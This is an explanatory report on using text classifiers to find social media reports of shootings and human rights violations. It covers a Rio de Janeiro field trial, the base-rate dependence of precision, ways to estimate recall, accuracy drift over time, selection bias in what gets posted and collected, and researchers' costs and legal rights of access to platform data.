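The model's mistakes tended to involve longer tweets and tweets with emojis. Analysts who used it noticed that it also had trouble with song lyrics about guns, which one analyst thought could fool a person too.

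### Five weeks in use

The live trial ran from the end of May to 2 July 2023. A program fetched new tweets containing the search terms, at first every 15 minutes and later every five, and the model classified them. Classification took about a second per tweet on an ordinary server. The analysts saw the results in a table with separate tabs for likely reports in Rio, rejected tweets and likely reports with no recognised location. They could send the usual follow-up question by clicking a button.

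Over the five weeks the tool collected 21,871 tweets, or about 625 a day. Five staff members used it, and the four who answered a survey afterwards said they had used it daily, although they were free to ignore it. They rated the model "good" or "excellent" and said it helped them find more reports. One said that searching the old way during a popular reality show was like "a treasure hunt" because so many unrelated tweets appeared. The analyst on the early shift, who had to catch up on everything posted between midnight and 6 am, found the new table far quicker to scan. Another discovered a shooting through a tweet in the tab for those without a recognised location. The writer's profile described the place in slang.

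These accounts are specific enough to be convincing, but they come from four people talking to the researchers who had built the tool for them. The four also complained that five minutes was too slow for following a gun battle, that they could not change the search terms, and that the tool lacked the profile photos that helped them decide whether to contact someone. They therefore kept their old Twitter screen open as well, mainly to follow events as they unfolded.

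For a more objective measure, the researchers counted how many people a day the team contacted about gunfire. Because the number of shootings or of people tweeting could have changed for reasons unrelated to the tool, they also counted contacts by Fogo Cruzado's team in Bahia, another Brazilian state, which followed the same method without the tool. The figures are average contacts a day, and the "before" period starts on 1 March 2023.

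| Team | Before | During the trial | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio de Janeiro | 17 | 24 | +7 |
| Bahia | 6 | 4 | −2 |

If Rio would otherwise have changed as Bahia did, it would have lost two contacts a day. It gained seven, so the estimated effect is nine extra contacts a day. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. Adjusting for the numbers of shootings and victims and the population of the affected cities gave a similar estimate of 9.7, with an uncertainty range of roughly 5 to 14.

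### How much do nine more contacts prove?

The estimate assumes that, without the tool, contacts in Rio would have changed as they did in Bahia. But contacts in Rio had been falling before the trial, while those in Bahia were steady. The estimate is too low if Rio's decline would have continued, and too high if contacts there would have recovered anyway. Two of the nine contacts in the estimate come from a small, unexplained drop in Bahia.

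The margin of 5 to 14 comes from 245 daily counts, but only one team had the tool and only one did not. The margin therefore does not account for other changes in Rio in June, such as the extra effort people often make when researchers are watching. Any such change would show up as an effect of the tool.

It is also unclear which part of the tool mattered. The analysts received a classifier, a clearer table, a wider search and a reply button at once. At five seconds a tweet, an analyst could read the day's 625 in less than an hour, so some of the benefit may have come from the table and the wider search. A trial in which the table showed unsorted tweets on some days and sorted ones on others would separate the classifier's effect from that of the other changes.

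A contact also does not always lead to a new verified event. Many people may tweet about the same burst of gunfire, and an analyst may write to several of them. If the team logged only 150 events in those six weeks of February and March, Twitter helped with about two or three a day. The team was then sending about 17 replies a day, or roughly seven for each of those events. At that rate, nine more contacts a day would add about one event, and fewer if many of the extra tweets concerned shootings the team already knew about. Belisario and colleagues acknowledge that a tool like theirs could mostly find more reports of the same events.

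The analysts' estimate was more encouraging. They thought they had verified more than 60% of the reports the model found and used them in new database records. This is the study's closest measure of what the organisation cares about, but the survey was sent two months after the trial, and analysts were asked for an impression rather than a count.

The researchers used the daily number of shootings recorded in Fogo Cruzado's database only to adjust their estimate, but it could have served as a result. A successful tool should raise that number, so holding it constant may hide part of the tool's effect. The team could also have repeated its log of sources during the trial to see whether Twitter's share of events went up.

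The tool could not speed up verification, which the analysts said took even longer than finding reports. If an analyst spends two hours of a shift searching and three verifying, a tool that halves the search time frees one hour out of five, and following up each extra contact uses some of that hour. A team with no spare time to verify would gain little from a longer list of leads.

The best evidence that the tool helped may be that the team chose to keep using it after the study ended, until Twitter's restrictions on data access forced them to stop in March 2024. They already had too many sources to watch, so they would have had little reason to keep a tool that wasted their time.

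### Other deployments

Belisario and colleagues describe their study as the first systematic evaluation of a language model helping human rights analysts in live use. As of December 2026, no later trial appears to have compared a monitoring group's work with and without a classifier of social media posts.

Developers have, however, built more tools with the groups that will use them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Conflict Analysis* (2026) describes classifiers for polarising posts in Kenya and hate speech in Sudan. Local peacebuilders helped define the categories and label the examples, and the finished models are free to download. The white paper reports fewer errors caused by misread cultural references and a stronger sense among practitioners that the tools were theirs. The accuracy results, like the Iraqi laboratory scores, come from held-out test sets, so they do not show whether peacebuilders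 learned of a threat any sooner.

*Operationalizing AI for Good* (2025) describes a project to replace a classifier already in use at Insecurity Insight, an organisation that supplies aid agencies and health workers with reports on violence and other dangers. The existing classifier picked out relevant news articles, which the organisation's experts then reviewed and summarised, but it handled only English and a fixed set of categories. The case shows that a small organisation can make a classifier part of its routine, but news articles are easier to classify than public social media posts.

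In *Civil Society in the Loop* (2025), developers working with civil society groups compared two models for a Telegram monitoring program, one specially trained and one given instructions in a prompt. They were still building prototypes of both into the software when the paper was published, so they had no results from daily use.

Most groups may not have reached even that point. *Ctrl-F-Resist* (2026) examined how civil society organisations, working mainly in German, monitor the far right online. They did most of this work by hand, with help from tools they could adapt, such as Telegram's built-in translation, automatic podcast transcripts and small programs that send an alert when a keyword appears. Only a few used, or planned to use, a paid Telegram monitoring service or automated hate speech detection.

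## How far can the accuracy figures be trusted?

The Rio classifier had a precision of 0.94 on its hand-checked test, the Iraqi one 0.825 and the Telegram one 0.47. Precision depends heavily on the mixture of posts in the test, and the researchers used very different mixtures, so these figures don't show which classifier is best or worst.

Reports of violations made up only 1.7% of the randomly sampled Telegram sentences and 11.5% of the Arabic tweets. The Iraq team had found those tweets by searching for violent words and had removed disputed cases. The share was about 39% (470 of 1,211 tweets) in the hand-checked Rio test by Belisario and colleagues, and 50% by design in the language-model test in *Cross-Lingual Stability and Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Models for Humanitarian NLP*.

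### From recall to precision

To see what the mixture does, it helps to start from two numbers that don't depend on it. One is recall. The other is the false-positive rate, the share of irrelevant posts that a classifier wrongly flags. Out of all posts, the rightly flagged ones make up recall × base rate, and the wrongly flagged ones make up false-positive rate × (1 − base rate). Precision is the first divided by the sum of both:

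precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

The formula applies to any yes-or-no classifier, and *PhreshPhish* (2025) uses it for software that detects scam websites.

Take a recall of 0.68 and a false-positive rate of 0.06, which are typical of the three best models in the language-model test. If half the posts are relevant:

precision = 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.03) ≈ 0.92

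If 2% are relevant:

precision = 0.0136 / (0.0136 + 0.0588) ≈ 0.19

| Per million posts | 50% relevant | 2% relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Reports rightly flagged | 340,000 | 13,600 |
| False alarms | 30,000 | 58,800 |
| Reports missed | 160,000 | 6,400 |
| Precision | 92% | 19% |

The classifier is the same in both columns. It flags relevant posts at about 11 times the rate it flags irrelevant ones, but the second column has 49 irrelevant posts for every relevant one.

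When relevant posts are rare, reducing the false-positive rate improves precision more than raising recall does. If 2% of posts are relevant, perfect recall would raise precision only from 19% to 25%, while halving the false-positive rate to 3% would raise it to 32%. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) attributes a spam filter's steady precision as spam became rarer to its false-positive rate of only 0.82%.

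Passos, Miranda and Cavalcanti (2026), in *MISO-BR*, did this calculation for a classifier of misogynistic posts built on the same Portuguese language model family as the Rio tool. The classifier had a precision of 0.84 on a balanced test. That would fall to 0.22 at a base rate of 5%, and to 0.05 at 1%, meaning 19 of every 20 flags would be false alarms.

F1 also changes with the base rate, because it is calculated partly from precision. The classifier in the table has an F1 of 0.78 in the first column and 0.29 in the second. Passos and colleagues therefore declined to compare their F1 scores with the 0.57 reported for an earlier Brazilian collection, although theirs were higher.

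### The same base rate for everyone

The formula also gives an estimate of what each classifier's precision would be if 2% of posts were relevant. The shares below are for the test sets alone, so they differ slightly from those above.

| Test | Relevant items | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision in the test | Precision at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegram | 1.4% | 0.82 | 1.4% | 0.47 | 0.55 |
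| Iraq | 11.6% | 0.69 | 1.9% | 0.825 | 0.42 |
| Rio | 39% | 0.87 | 3.8% | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| Language models | 50% | 0.68 | 6% | 0.92 | 0.19 |

The order is almost reversed, and the Telegram classifier now comes first. This ranking isn't reliable either, because the false-positive rate depends on what the irrelevant posts are like. Every irrelevant tweet in the Rio test contained a word such as "shot", and those in the Iraqi test all contained violent words. The Telegram classifier mostly had to reject ordinary sentences about politics and the war, which is easier. On a random sample of Portuguese tweets, the Rio classifier would probably raise far fewer false alarms per thousand.

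The labels differ as well. The Iraq team removed disputed tweets, which probably improved both of its figures. The Telegram team took a second look at sentences flagged by an early classifier, which probably raised its recall. The Telegram figures are also based on sentences, while the others are based on whole posts. Researchers could run one language model on all four test sets to find out how much of the difference comes from the tests, since such a model needs no separate training for each language.

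A test set can also differ from the posts that the same group monitors. The Rio test set contained about 40 tweets for each day of April 2023, while the live tool collected about 625 a day, partly because it also took in tweets with no recognised location. The share of real reports among the live tweets was almost certainly much lower than the test set's 39%, so the test's precision of 0.94 can't be assumed to apply to what the analysts saw.

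### What 45 sentences can show

With a different 45 reports in its test, the Telegram classifier might have found 33 or 41 instead of 37. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range of true values that fit the result reasonably well. One standard method for small samples, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share p, the number of items n and a constant z, which is 1.96 for a 95% interval:

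centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

margin = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 37/45 and n = 45, the centre is 0.80 and the margin 0.11, so the Telegram range is 0.69 to 0.91. The same method gives about 0.84 to 0.90 for Rio and 0.65 to 0.73 for Iraq. The Telegram range contains the Rio range and overlaps the Iraqi one, so even recall, which doesn't depend on the base rate, isn't enough to tell whether the Telegram classifier is better or worse than either.

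Passos and colleagues had only 180 test posts, so each post counted for more than half a percentage point of accuracy. Their four simplest models had accuracies between 0.656 and 0.678, a difference of four posts, and the researchers declined to say which was best.

The interval only accounts for chance in which items ended up in the test. It doesn't account for mistaken labels or for differences between kinds of report. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested ConfliBERT, a version of BERT trained on writing about political conflict, on many event categories. ConfliBERT detected 83% of events in common categories, 68% in moderately common ones and 53% in rare ones. A multilingual model that did about as well on common categories detected only 26% of events in rare ones. A group monitoring a rare violation should therefore expect lower recall than the headline figure, which mostly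 reflects common violations.

### Looking for the misses

In the Iraqi field test, 157 of 200 flagged tweets proved to be real reports, but the classifier's recall, the share of all real reports it flagged, could have been almost anything. Suppose those 200 tweets were everything it flagged in one day. Its recall would be 79% if people had posted 200 real reports that day, but 8% if they had posted 2,000.

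A random sample of the unflagged posts would settle the question. In the million-post example at 2%, the classifier flags 72,400 posts and leaves 927,600. An analyst who doesn't know the true figures could proceed like this:

1. Read 500 random flagged posts. If 94 are real reports, about 13,600 of all the flagged posts are.
2. Read 2,000 random unflagged posts. If 14 are real reports, the classifier missed about 6,500.
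3. Divide the reports found by all reports: 13,600 / (13,600 + 6,500) ≈ 0.68.

The recall estimate is the weakest figure because it depends on only 14 missed reports, found in a sample of 2,000 rejected posts. That result is compatible with a total of about 3,900 to 10,900 missed reports, which puts recall between 56% and 78%. This range is wide, but it is still much better than not knowing whether recall is 79% or 8%.

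Analysts can find more misses in the same reading time by concentrating on posts that scored just below the cut-off, where misses are more likely. They might read one in 50 of those and one in 1,000 of the rest, then count each miss as 50 or 1,000 missed posts, respectively. They still need to sample the lowest scores, because a classifier that fails on a dialect may give reports written in it very low scores. A single miss found there would add 1,000 posts to the estimate of missed posts.

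The sample should also include posts removed by an earlier step, such as a keyword filter. Passos and colleagues used a language model to discard 259 of the 614 comments they had collected from X before anyone labelled them. They admit that nobody checked the discarded comments, so the recall of their collection process is unknown.

Human readers also miss relevant posts. *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media* (2026) used language models to find posts about opioid drugs, and acknowledges that its human labels almost certainly contain mistakes because a reader won't know every slang word. If an analyst from another region doesn't recognise a local word for a militia, they will label a report that the classifier missed as irrelevant, and the estimated recall will be too high. Having a local speaker read the sample, with flagged and unflagged posts mixed together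 and no sign of which are which, would reduce this problem.

### Which mistake costs more?

The Rio and Telegram teams favoured recall. Belisario and colleagues reasoned that a missed tweet may mean an overlooked shooting, while a false alarm only gives an analyst more to read. The Iraq team favoured precision in live use.

*An NLP-Powered Human Rights Monitoring Platform* doesn't explain the preference, but the reason may be that the site's public page showed the latest 100 flagged tweets, apparently without anyone checking them first. If half had been false alarms, visitors would have seen 50 irrelevant tweets under a heading about human rights abuse. In Rio, by contrast, only analysts saw the false alarms.

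Choosing F2 amounts to setting a price on a missed report. The score can also be written in terms of counts:

F2 = 5 × hits / (5 × hits + 4 × misses + false alarms)

Under F2, a miss weighs as much as four false alarms. If a post takes five seconds to read, a missed report is equivalent to 20 seconds of reading, and most investigators would surely spend longer than that to avoid overlooking a killing. If a miss is m times as bad as a false alarm, the group should read every post whose chance of being a report is above 1/(m + 1). This threshold is 20% when m is 4, but only 1% when m is 99.

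This reasoning assumes that somebody has time to read every flagged post. In the million-post example, reading all 72,400 would take about 100 hours. A team with 40 hours would get through 28,800 and, if it read them in random order, would find about 5,400 of the 20,000 reports, an effective recall of 27%. If a stricter cut-off lowered recall to 0.50 and the false-positive rate to 0.015, the classifier would flag 24,700 posts. The team could read them all in about 34 hours and would find 10,000 reports, nearly twice as many, despite the classifier's lower recall.

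A simpler solution is to sort posts by score and read from the top until time runs out, which avoids choosing a cut-off in advance. But plainly worded news reports may fill the top of the list while hints from frightened people end up at the bottom, so it makes sense to reserve some reading time for lower-scoring posts.

How much a missed post matters also depends on how many people posted about the event. If three people report the same shelling and the classifier has a 68% chance of flagging each post independently, it will flag at least one of them 97% of the time. In practice the chance is lower, because neighbours use the same slang and the classifier may miss all three posts for the same reason. When a single relative posts about a disappearance, as in Darsa, missing that post means missing the disappearance. Precision is therefore a more reasonable priority for a group tracking large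 attacks than for one looking for disappearances.

A group that counts flagged posts to follow trends could miss a doubling of reports. In the million-post example, the classifier flags 72,400 posts when there are 20,000 reports. If the number of reports doubled, the flags would rise to only 84,800, or 17% more, because most of them are false alarms unrelated to the violence.

One classifier can serve several purposes if the group sets a separate cut-off for each. The Iraqi site could have used a strict cut-off for the public page and a looser one for the analysts.

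### Accuracy over time

A classifier learns from posts written in a particular period, and later posts may use different slang or name different towns. The Telegram posts date from 24 February to 11 September 2022, and the team divided them randomly into training and test sets. Both sets therefore cover the same months, and the test scores don't measure how well the classifier would have worked on posts from 2023. The automatically extracted keyword list illustrates the problem with later posts, because it includes "Bucha" and "Mariupol". In spring 2022 those names often appeared in new reports of attacks, but in later years they would appear more often in commemorations and news of trials.

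A recent study suggests that classifiers can lose much of their accuracy on comments written later than their training data. Alim, Tamim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?*, collected about 200,000 Facebook and YouTube comments from the 2024 uprising in Bangladesh, which brought down the government. People labelled each comment positive, neutral or negative. Four language models trained on a random selection from the whole period had F1 scores between 0.66 and 0.72. When the researchers trained the models only on comments up to 5 August and tested them on the rest of the month, the scores fell by 19 to 28 points. The best model's accuracy dropped from 75% to about 54%.

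Part of that drop may be due to the size of the training set rather than time, since models usually do worse with less data. The models trained on the early weeks had about 40,000 comments up to 4 August plus one more day's comments, compared with about 140,000 for the random selection. A classifier of violation reports may well show a smaller drop, because sentiment is likely to become outdated faster than reports of violence. "At last, justice" can change its meaning when a government falls, while "they shot my brother" means much the same before and after. The result is best taken as a warning that a random split can hide a serious loss of accuracy.

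The models did about as badly on 6–20 August as on 21–31 August, so their accuracy seems to have dropped all at once around the fall of the government and declined little afterwards. If this is typical, a group should recheck its classifier after a major event, such as a new offensive or an internet shutdown, rather than wait for an annual review.

*Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) cites earlier studies that found similar losses in hate speech detection and other kinds of text classification. *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events* (2025) uses a stricter test for crisis tweets, training classifiers on earlier disasters and testing them on later ones. Monitoring groups could adapt this test to conflicts by training a classifier on one offensive and testing it on the next.

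The Rio test, which split its data by date, comes closest to this, and its recall of 0.87 is reassuring for the first few months. Belisario and colleagues expected the wording of gunfire reports to change over years, and warned that most non-profits could not afford continual retraining. Their study did not check accuracy again later.

A prompted language model goes out of date differently because it hasn't learned from one period's labelled posts. Its training data may still not include a new militia's name, and the examples in its prompt can become outdated. In the Bangladesh study, GPT-4o mini reached 76% accuracy with seven examples and no special training, but it had trouble with comments whose meaning depended on the stage of the uprising. The cross-lingual study used fixed test sets and did not measure change over time.

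Sometimes the categories go out of date. *Temporal Narrative Monitoring in Dynamic Information Environments* (2026), which analyses posts during a crisis in Venezuela, points out that a classifier with fixed labels depends on people already knowing what to look for. If an army adopts a new practice, such as confiscating phones at checkpoints, a classifier trained on killings and shelling won't flag it, even if its training data is recent.

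A group can easily misjudge whether its classifier is getting worse. If the share of relevant posts fell from 2% to 1% in a quiet month, the precision of the classifier in the worked example would drop from 19% to 10% without any change in the classifier. Conversely, if people adopt a new word for an air strike and the classifier misses every post that uses it, its precision may stay the same.

Retraining on the posts that analysts have already checked won't solve this, because the classifier had flagged all of them. It would learn to avoid old false alarms, but its training data still wouldn't include the new word. The new word would turn up in the random sample of unflagged posts, so a group that repeats the sample every month or two gets both a current estimate of recall and new training examples. After training on those examples, the group needs a fresh sample for the next test.

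## Who and what is missing from the data?

By checking a sample of unflagged posts, an analyst can find reports that the classifier missed, but not events that nobody posted about or posts that the group never collected. These gaps matter most when a group wants to know how much violence there is, where it is worst or who commits it, because some events are much more likely than others to enter the data. Statisticians call the resulting distortion selection bias.

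An event has to get through five steps before an analyst sees it. Somebody must witness it, somebody must post about it, the post must stay online, the group must collect it, and the classifier must recognise it. The table gives invented figures for two kinds of event in and around Darsa. Each percentage is a share of the events that got through the previous step.

| Step | Shelling in Darsa | Disappearance in a nearby village |
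|---|---|---|
| Witnessed | 100% | 70% |
| Posted | 80% | 30% |
| Still online | 90% | 90% |
| Collected | 70% | 40% |
| Recognised | 80% | 50% |
| All five steps | 40% | 4% |

If there were 100 shellings and 500 disappearances in a year, the group would list about 40 shellings and 19 disappearances. Readers would think shelling was about twice as common as disappearance, when disappearances were five times as common.

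### People who don't post

Larger events are more likely to become known, which Price and Ball (2014) call event size bias. Both are statisticians at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), which does statistical work for truth commissions and courts. Their paper, *Big Data, Selection Bias, and the Statistical Patterns of Mortality in Conflict*, contrasts a market bombing, which draws attention from many news organisations, with the killing of one person at night by men who hide the body. The victim's family may be too afraid to report the killing, and the body may not be found for a long time.

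Event size bias would exist on social media even if every post had the same chance of reaching an analyst, because an event that ten people post about has ten times as many chances to be noticed as an event that one person posts about.

Distance and danger also keep events out of the data, but HRDAG's *Core Concepts* names trust as the most frequent source of bias, because some victims and witnesses trust the organisation collecting the data and others don't. People can post publicly without trusting any organisation, but the police or a militia can read their posts, so anyone who fears reprisals has a strong reason to stay silent.

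Others cannot post at all because they have no signal or no way to charge a phone, as was the case for some people in eastern Congo in 2008. If a government cuts off the internet during an offensive, posts stop when violence may be at its worst. Some people will post about it once the connection returns, and a group that counts posts by date will record the violence in the wrong week.

Many people also post where outsiders can't look, such as private WhatsApp groups. About a third of the shootings in the Rio analysts' log had no Twitter source, so a classifier that uses only Twitter data could have missed many of them. The log also leaves out shootings that the analysts never heard of, so Twitter probably covered a smaller share of all shootings than of those in the log.

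### Posts that platforms remove

Some posts disappear before a monitoring group can save them. Human Rights Watch reported in 2020 that about 11% of the social media content it had cited as evidence of abuses since 2007 was no longer online. Researchers had found that content before it disappeared, but when a platform's software blocks a post during upload, investigators may never learn that it existed.

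Platforms have good reasons to remove violent material. Armed groups publish executions to frighten people and attract recruits, and children may come across the footage by accident. A 2021 EU regulation also requires platforms to remove terrorist content within one hour of an official order. Platforms receive far too many posts for people to review each one, so they rely heavily on software.

A witness and a perpetrator may publish the same clip, one to expose a killing and the other to boast about it. Similarly, a militia may post a threat that a resident then quotes word for word to warn neighbours. When a platform removes a video, its caption disappears too, and suspending an account can remove years of a local reporter's posts at once.

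Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, report more recent figures from an audit of Instagram and TikTok during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 German federal election. Between 17.7% and 23.3% of the TikTok posts became inaccessible within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules. The rate was roughly twice as high for political posts. TikTok had shown these posts to the audit's test accounts during elections, so the rate for posts documenting violence in a war could be higher or lower.

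Researchers usually cannot find out why a particular post disappeared. The official research tools leave out most of the platforms' moderation labels, according to Bekavac and Palmieri. A monitoring group therefore can't easily tell whether a platform removed a post for showing violence or the user deleted it out of fear.

Human Rights Watch proposed an independent body to preserve removed posts that might be evidence of serious crimes. The EU regulation does a small part of this by making platforms keep removed terrorist content for six months, but mainly for appeals and terrorism cases. By contrast, Meta, in *Secure computing platforms*, tells most researchers who use its data to delete their copies of posts that are no longer in its library. This protects people who have taken down their own posts, but it also means researchers may have to delete their copies of posts that the platform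 removed. Investigators who find a public post themselves usually save a copy at once.

### Posts without a place

A group can collect a post and still not know which town it is about. Twitter estimated, in documentation cited by Belisario and colleagues, that only 1% to 2% of tweets had a location tag and that 30% to 40% came from accounts with a location in the profile. If those figures held for 1,000 tweets about Darsa, between 580 and 700 would have neither.

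The location in a Twitter profile may be misleading, since someone who fled Darsa may still have the town listed. People who are afraid also have good reason to leave the field blank, so a search limited to tweets with a location probably misses many of the witnesses most at risk.

Looking for place names in the text works better for well-known cities than for a street that locals call by a nickname. Searching by language instead excludes posts in other languages. When Belisario and colleagues gathered general tweets for training, they collected only those that Twitter had labelled as Portuguese. A group that did the same with Arabic in northern Iraq would miss reports in Kurdish.

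### What it costs to collect posts

Twitter gave academic researchers special access to its data until July 2023. The Rio team then collected tweets with another tool, which stopped working in March 2024 when the company tightened its restrictions further. Belisario and colleagues reported that reading more than 3,000 tweets a month through the official route cost $5,000 a month, which few non-profits could pay.

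X, formerly Twitter, has since ended its flat rates of $200 and $5,000 a month, according to Duong (2026) in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model*. In July 2026 X charged half a US cent for each post and one cent for each user profile. A group can read up to 3 million posts a month at these rates, according to the November version of X's pricing page, and X negotiates contracts with customers who want more.

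Small, targeted searches are now affordable, but broad ones are not. The Rio tool collected about 625 tweets a day, which would cost about $95 a month, plus up to $190 if the team also fetched every writer's profile. The 96 million Mexican tweets that Chen and Neill studied would cost $480,000 and take 32 months to collect under the cap.

Paying by the post also rewards narrow keywords, which miss plainly worded accounts such as the Darsa post about soldiers who took five men.

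Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, closed the widely used monitoring tool CrowdTangle in August 2024. GIJN's *Two Years Ago, Meta Killed CrowdTangle* (2026) reports that more than 100 watchdog groups and others had signed a petition warning that the closure would silence nearly all outside efforts to identify incitement to violence.

CrowdTangle's official replacement is the Meta Content Library, a searchable collection of public posts. Applicants must belong to a qualified academic or research institution (Meta, *Get access*), and a French data centre, CASD, has reviewed their applications since December 2025 (Meta, 2025). Bellingcat's guide for investigators, *Meta Content Library*, gives a limit of 500,000 results a week and notes that the library lacks some of CrowdTangle's features for following posts over time.

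Researchers can analyse the data for free on Meta's own computing platform, according to the *FAQ* of SOMAR, the University of Michigan's social media archive. SOMAR runs an alternative platform, and since March 2026 it has charged new users $1,000 to start and $371 a month. Researchers cannot export the raw posts from SOMAR's platform, so it is unsuitable for a group that needs to keep evidence.

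These rules mostly favour universities and established charities abroad. Three volunteers in Darsa who know every street but have no institution behind them would probably not qualify.

Independent tools fill some of the gap. GIJN describes Arbiter, a tool that uses language models to collect and analyse posts from Facebook, Instagram, X, TikTok and several other platforms. Users from more than 100 organisations have registered. But Arbiter gets its posts through the platforms' official data access, from academic collections and from companies that copy data from websites, so it lacks any post that none of these sources has.

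### What the official tools leave out

Approved researchers do not see everything ordinary users see. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) audited Instagram and TikTok in *Platforms' Research API Data Access*. They set up two test accounts, recorded every post the platforms showed those accounts and then tried to retrieve the same posts through the research tools.

In the audit, 49.35% of the posts that Instagram recommended were missing from the Meta Content Library because the accounts behind them had too few followers. Recommended posts tend to be popular, and ordinary residents are likely to have even smaller accounts, so the library probably excludes a larger share of eyewitness posts. Stories and live streams were also missing, because they disappear after 24 hours and the tools can take up to four days to add new material.

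*TikTok's Research API* (2025) reports that the videos of at least 1% of creators were unavailable through TikTok's tool for researchers, beyond the exclusions that TikTok had announced, and that the tool's error messages gave no reason. Researchers have no way to check whether the missing accounts are concentrated in one country or among people who post about violence. If they are, the effect on a monitoring project could be large.

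### Access rights in the European Union

Article 40(12) of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to let eligible researchers use publicly accessible data. A separate provision covers non-public data, which matters less to groups that search public posts.

The right applies to research on "systemic risks" in the EU, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections. The researchers can be based elsewhere, as Tech Policy Press' *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* points out. A study of incitement against migrants in Germany would fit easily. A group documenting disappearances in Darsa would have to explain how those disappearances relate to risks inside the EU, so the law may do little for many of the conflicts where independent monitoring is most needed.

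Enforcement has been slow. In October 2025 the European Commission provisionally found Meta and TikTok in breach (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta breach their transparency obligations*). In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, including €40 million for failing to give researchers proper access.

The European Commission accepted a plan from X in July 2026. According to *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026), X will process applications faster, give eligible researchers free access and change its terms to let them scrape public posts (copy them from the website with software). X has six months to do this, so the deadline falls in January 2027. The board of national regulators thought the plan as a whole was insufficient.

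X may not give researchers the access it has promised. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies*, cites a public tracker of applications that listed no researcher as having obtained direct access from X, and notes that the legal dispute over the fine is still before the court. Bekavac and Palmieri add that X has promised "appropriate volumes" of data without defining them, and that dropping a contractual ban on scraping does not oblige X to stop blocking it by technical means. If X does keep its promises, a group whose research qualifies could get posts for free that others pay for.

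### Rising reports, falling killings

A group could still tell from incomplete data whether violence was rising if the missing share stayed the same, but Price and Ball argue that it seldom does. The invented figures below show how a count can move in the opposite direction from the number of killings.

| Month | Killings | Share reported online | Killings reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 20% | 40 |
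| February | 160 | 30% | 48 |
| March | 120 | 50% | 60 |

Killings fell by 40% while reported killings rose by 50%. Something as ordinary as a repaired phone mast or a new local news channel could explain the rise in reports. A chart of the last column would show the reports accurately but would mislead anyone who used it to measure violence.

Price and Ball use the term "coverage rate" for the share of events that enter the data. Comparing raw counts from two months, two regions or two armies is safe only if both have the same coverage rate, and nobody can know the rate without knowing or estimating the true total. In HRDAG's *Why raw data doesn't support analysis of violence*, a member of the group explains to a journalist why it would not share its list of Syrian deaths for a graphic of deaths over time. The list was very long, but a larger sample gets closer to the truth only if it is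 random, and the documented deaths were not a random sample.

Price and Ball found the problem in real data from the Syrian governorate of Tartus. Four organisations kept lists of people killed there, and all four recorded a peak in May 2013, the month of an alleged massacre in Banias. Three lists showed little violence before or after the peak, but the fourth showed killings rising month after month for a year beforehand. An aid agency with only the first three lists might have concluded that Tartus was safe apart from one terrible event. The fourth list may also have missed many killings, so it can't be treated as correct either.

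Price and Ball examined the Iraq Body Count, a database of violent deaths compiled from media and other reports. An earlier comparison of the database with US military records had found that 94.1% of events with at least 20 deaths probably appeared in both, against 17.4% of killings of one person. Price and Ball found that nearly a third of the single killings in the database had only one source and almost none had three or more, while larger events tended to have several. Since so many small events had only one source, the database probably missed others entirely. Adding more media sources would help little, because journalists tend to cover the same large events.

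Bias can remain in data even after decades of careful scholarship. In *First Things First*, Gohdes and Price (2013) reanalysed the sources behind the most comprehensive collection of battle-death data and concluded that researchers could not tell from it whether battle deaths had risen or fallen since the Second World War.

### The information effect

Human rights researchers have argued for years about a related problem in annual country reports. Two widely used sets of scores, the Political Terror Scale and the CIRI dataset, are made by people who grade each government from reports by the US State Department and Amnesty International. Clark and Sikkink (2013) argued in *Information Effects and Human Rights Data* that monitors now have far more information than in the 1970s, and that this can make governments look worse even when their behaviour has not changed. They compared this to medical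 screening, which finds more disease when doctors test more people.

Part of their evidence was that governments with longer reports got worse scores, even after controlling for the previous score. They also advised extra caution after comparing the scores with the records of truth commissions in Latin America. Another political scientist, Christopher Fariss, argued that monitors had also raised their standards and now counted acts as violations that they once did not.

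David Richards disagreed, arguing that a report can grow longer without affecting the score because coders look for particular words such as "widespread" or "systematic". If those words still lead to the same scores, the scores remain comparable.

Greene, Park and Colaresi, in *Machine Learning Human Rights and Wrongs*, used text classifiers to test whether coders had always turned the words of State Department reports into Political Terror Scale scores in the same way. They trained each classifier to predict scores from the reports of a different ten-year period, then tested them all on reports from 2006 to 2010. The older the training reports, the less accurate the predictions, although age should have made little difference if the coding had been consistent. The recent reports were not simply harder to score, because classifiers tested on reports from their own period were right about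 75% of the time, whether the period was early or late.

The result supports the view that something changed, but not that monitors just became stricter. If stricter monitoring were the only change, programs trained on old reports should have consistently predicted milder scores than the coders gave in recent years, but they did not. Instead, terms for particular abuses, such as rape and internal displacement, became more useful for predicting scores.

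A later study, *Human Rights are (Increasingly) Plural* (Park, Greene and Colaresi, 2020), found that the language of State Department reports had not become more negative as information grew, apart from a slight early decline on one of two measures. The reports had begun to judge more specific rights and distinguish more finely between them. This seems the most convincing reading of the evidence so far. More information changes which wrongs monitors write about, so a total score mixes long-reported and newly reported wrongs.

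If a group that classifies posts adds the confiscation of phones to its definition of a violation in June, its count of violations will rise in June. It can avoid this by applying the new definition to its saved posts from earlier months, provided it also kept the posts it hadn't flagged.

### Does a classifier narrow the gaps?

Human coders may become stricter or more tired over the years, but a fixed classifier gives the same text the same score every time. A group that runs one version over five years of saved posts can therefore rule out changes in its own judgement as the cause of a trend, but not changes in what people post, how they phrase it or which posts a platform makes available.

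Classifiers could also help analysts find people they used to overlook, as the Rio tool did by showing likely reports with no recognised location. But Belisario and colleagues warn that a classifier may systematically miss people who write in a certain way. The Arabic classifier's trouble with dialect is an example. Belisario and colleagues consider it an open question whether such tools make the information effect worse.

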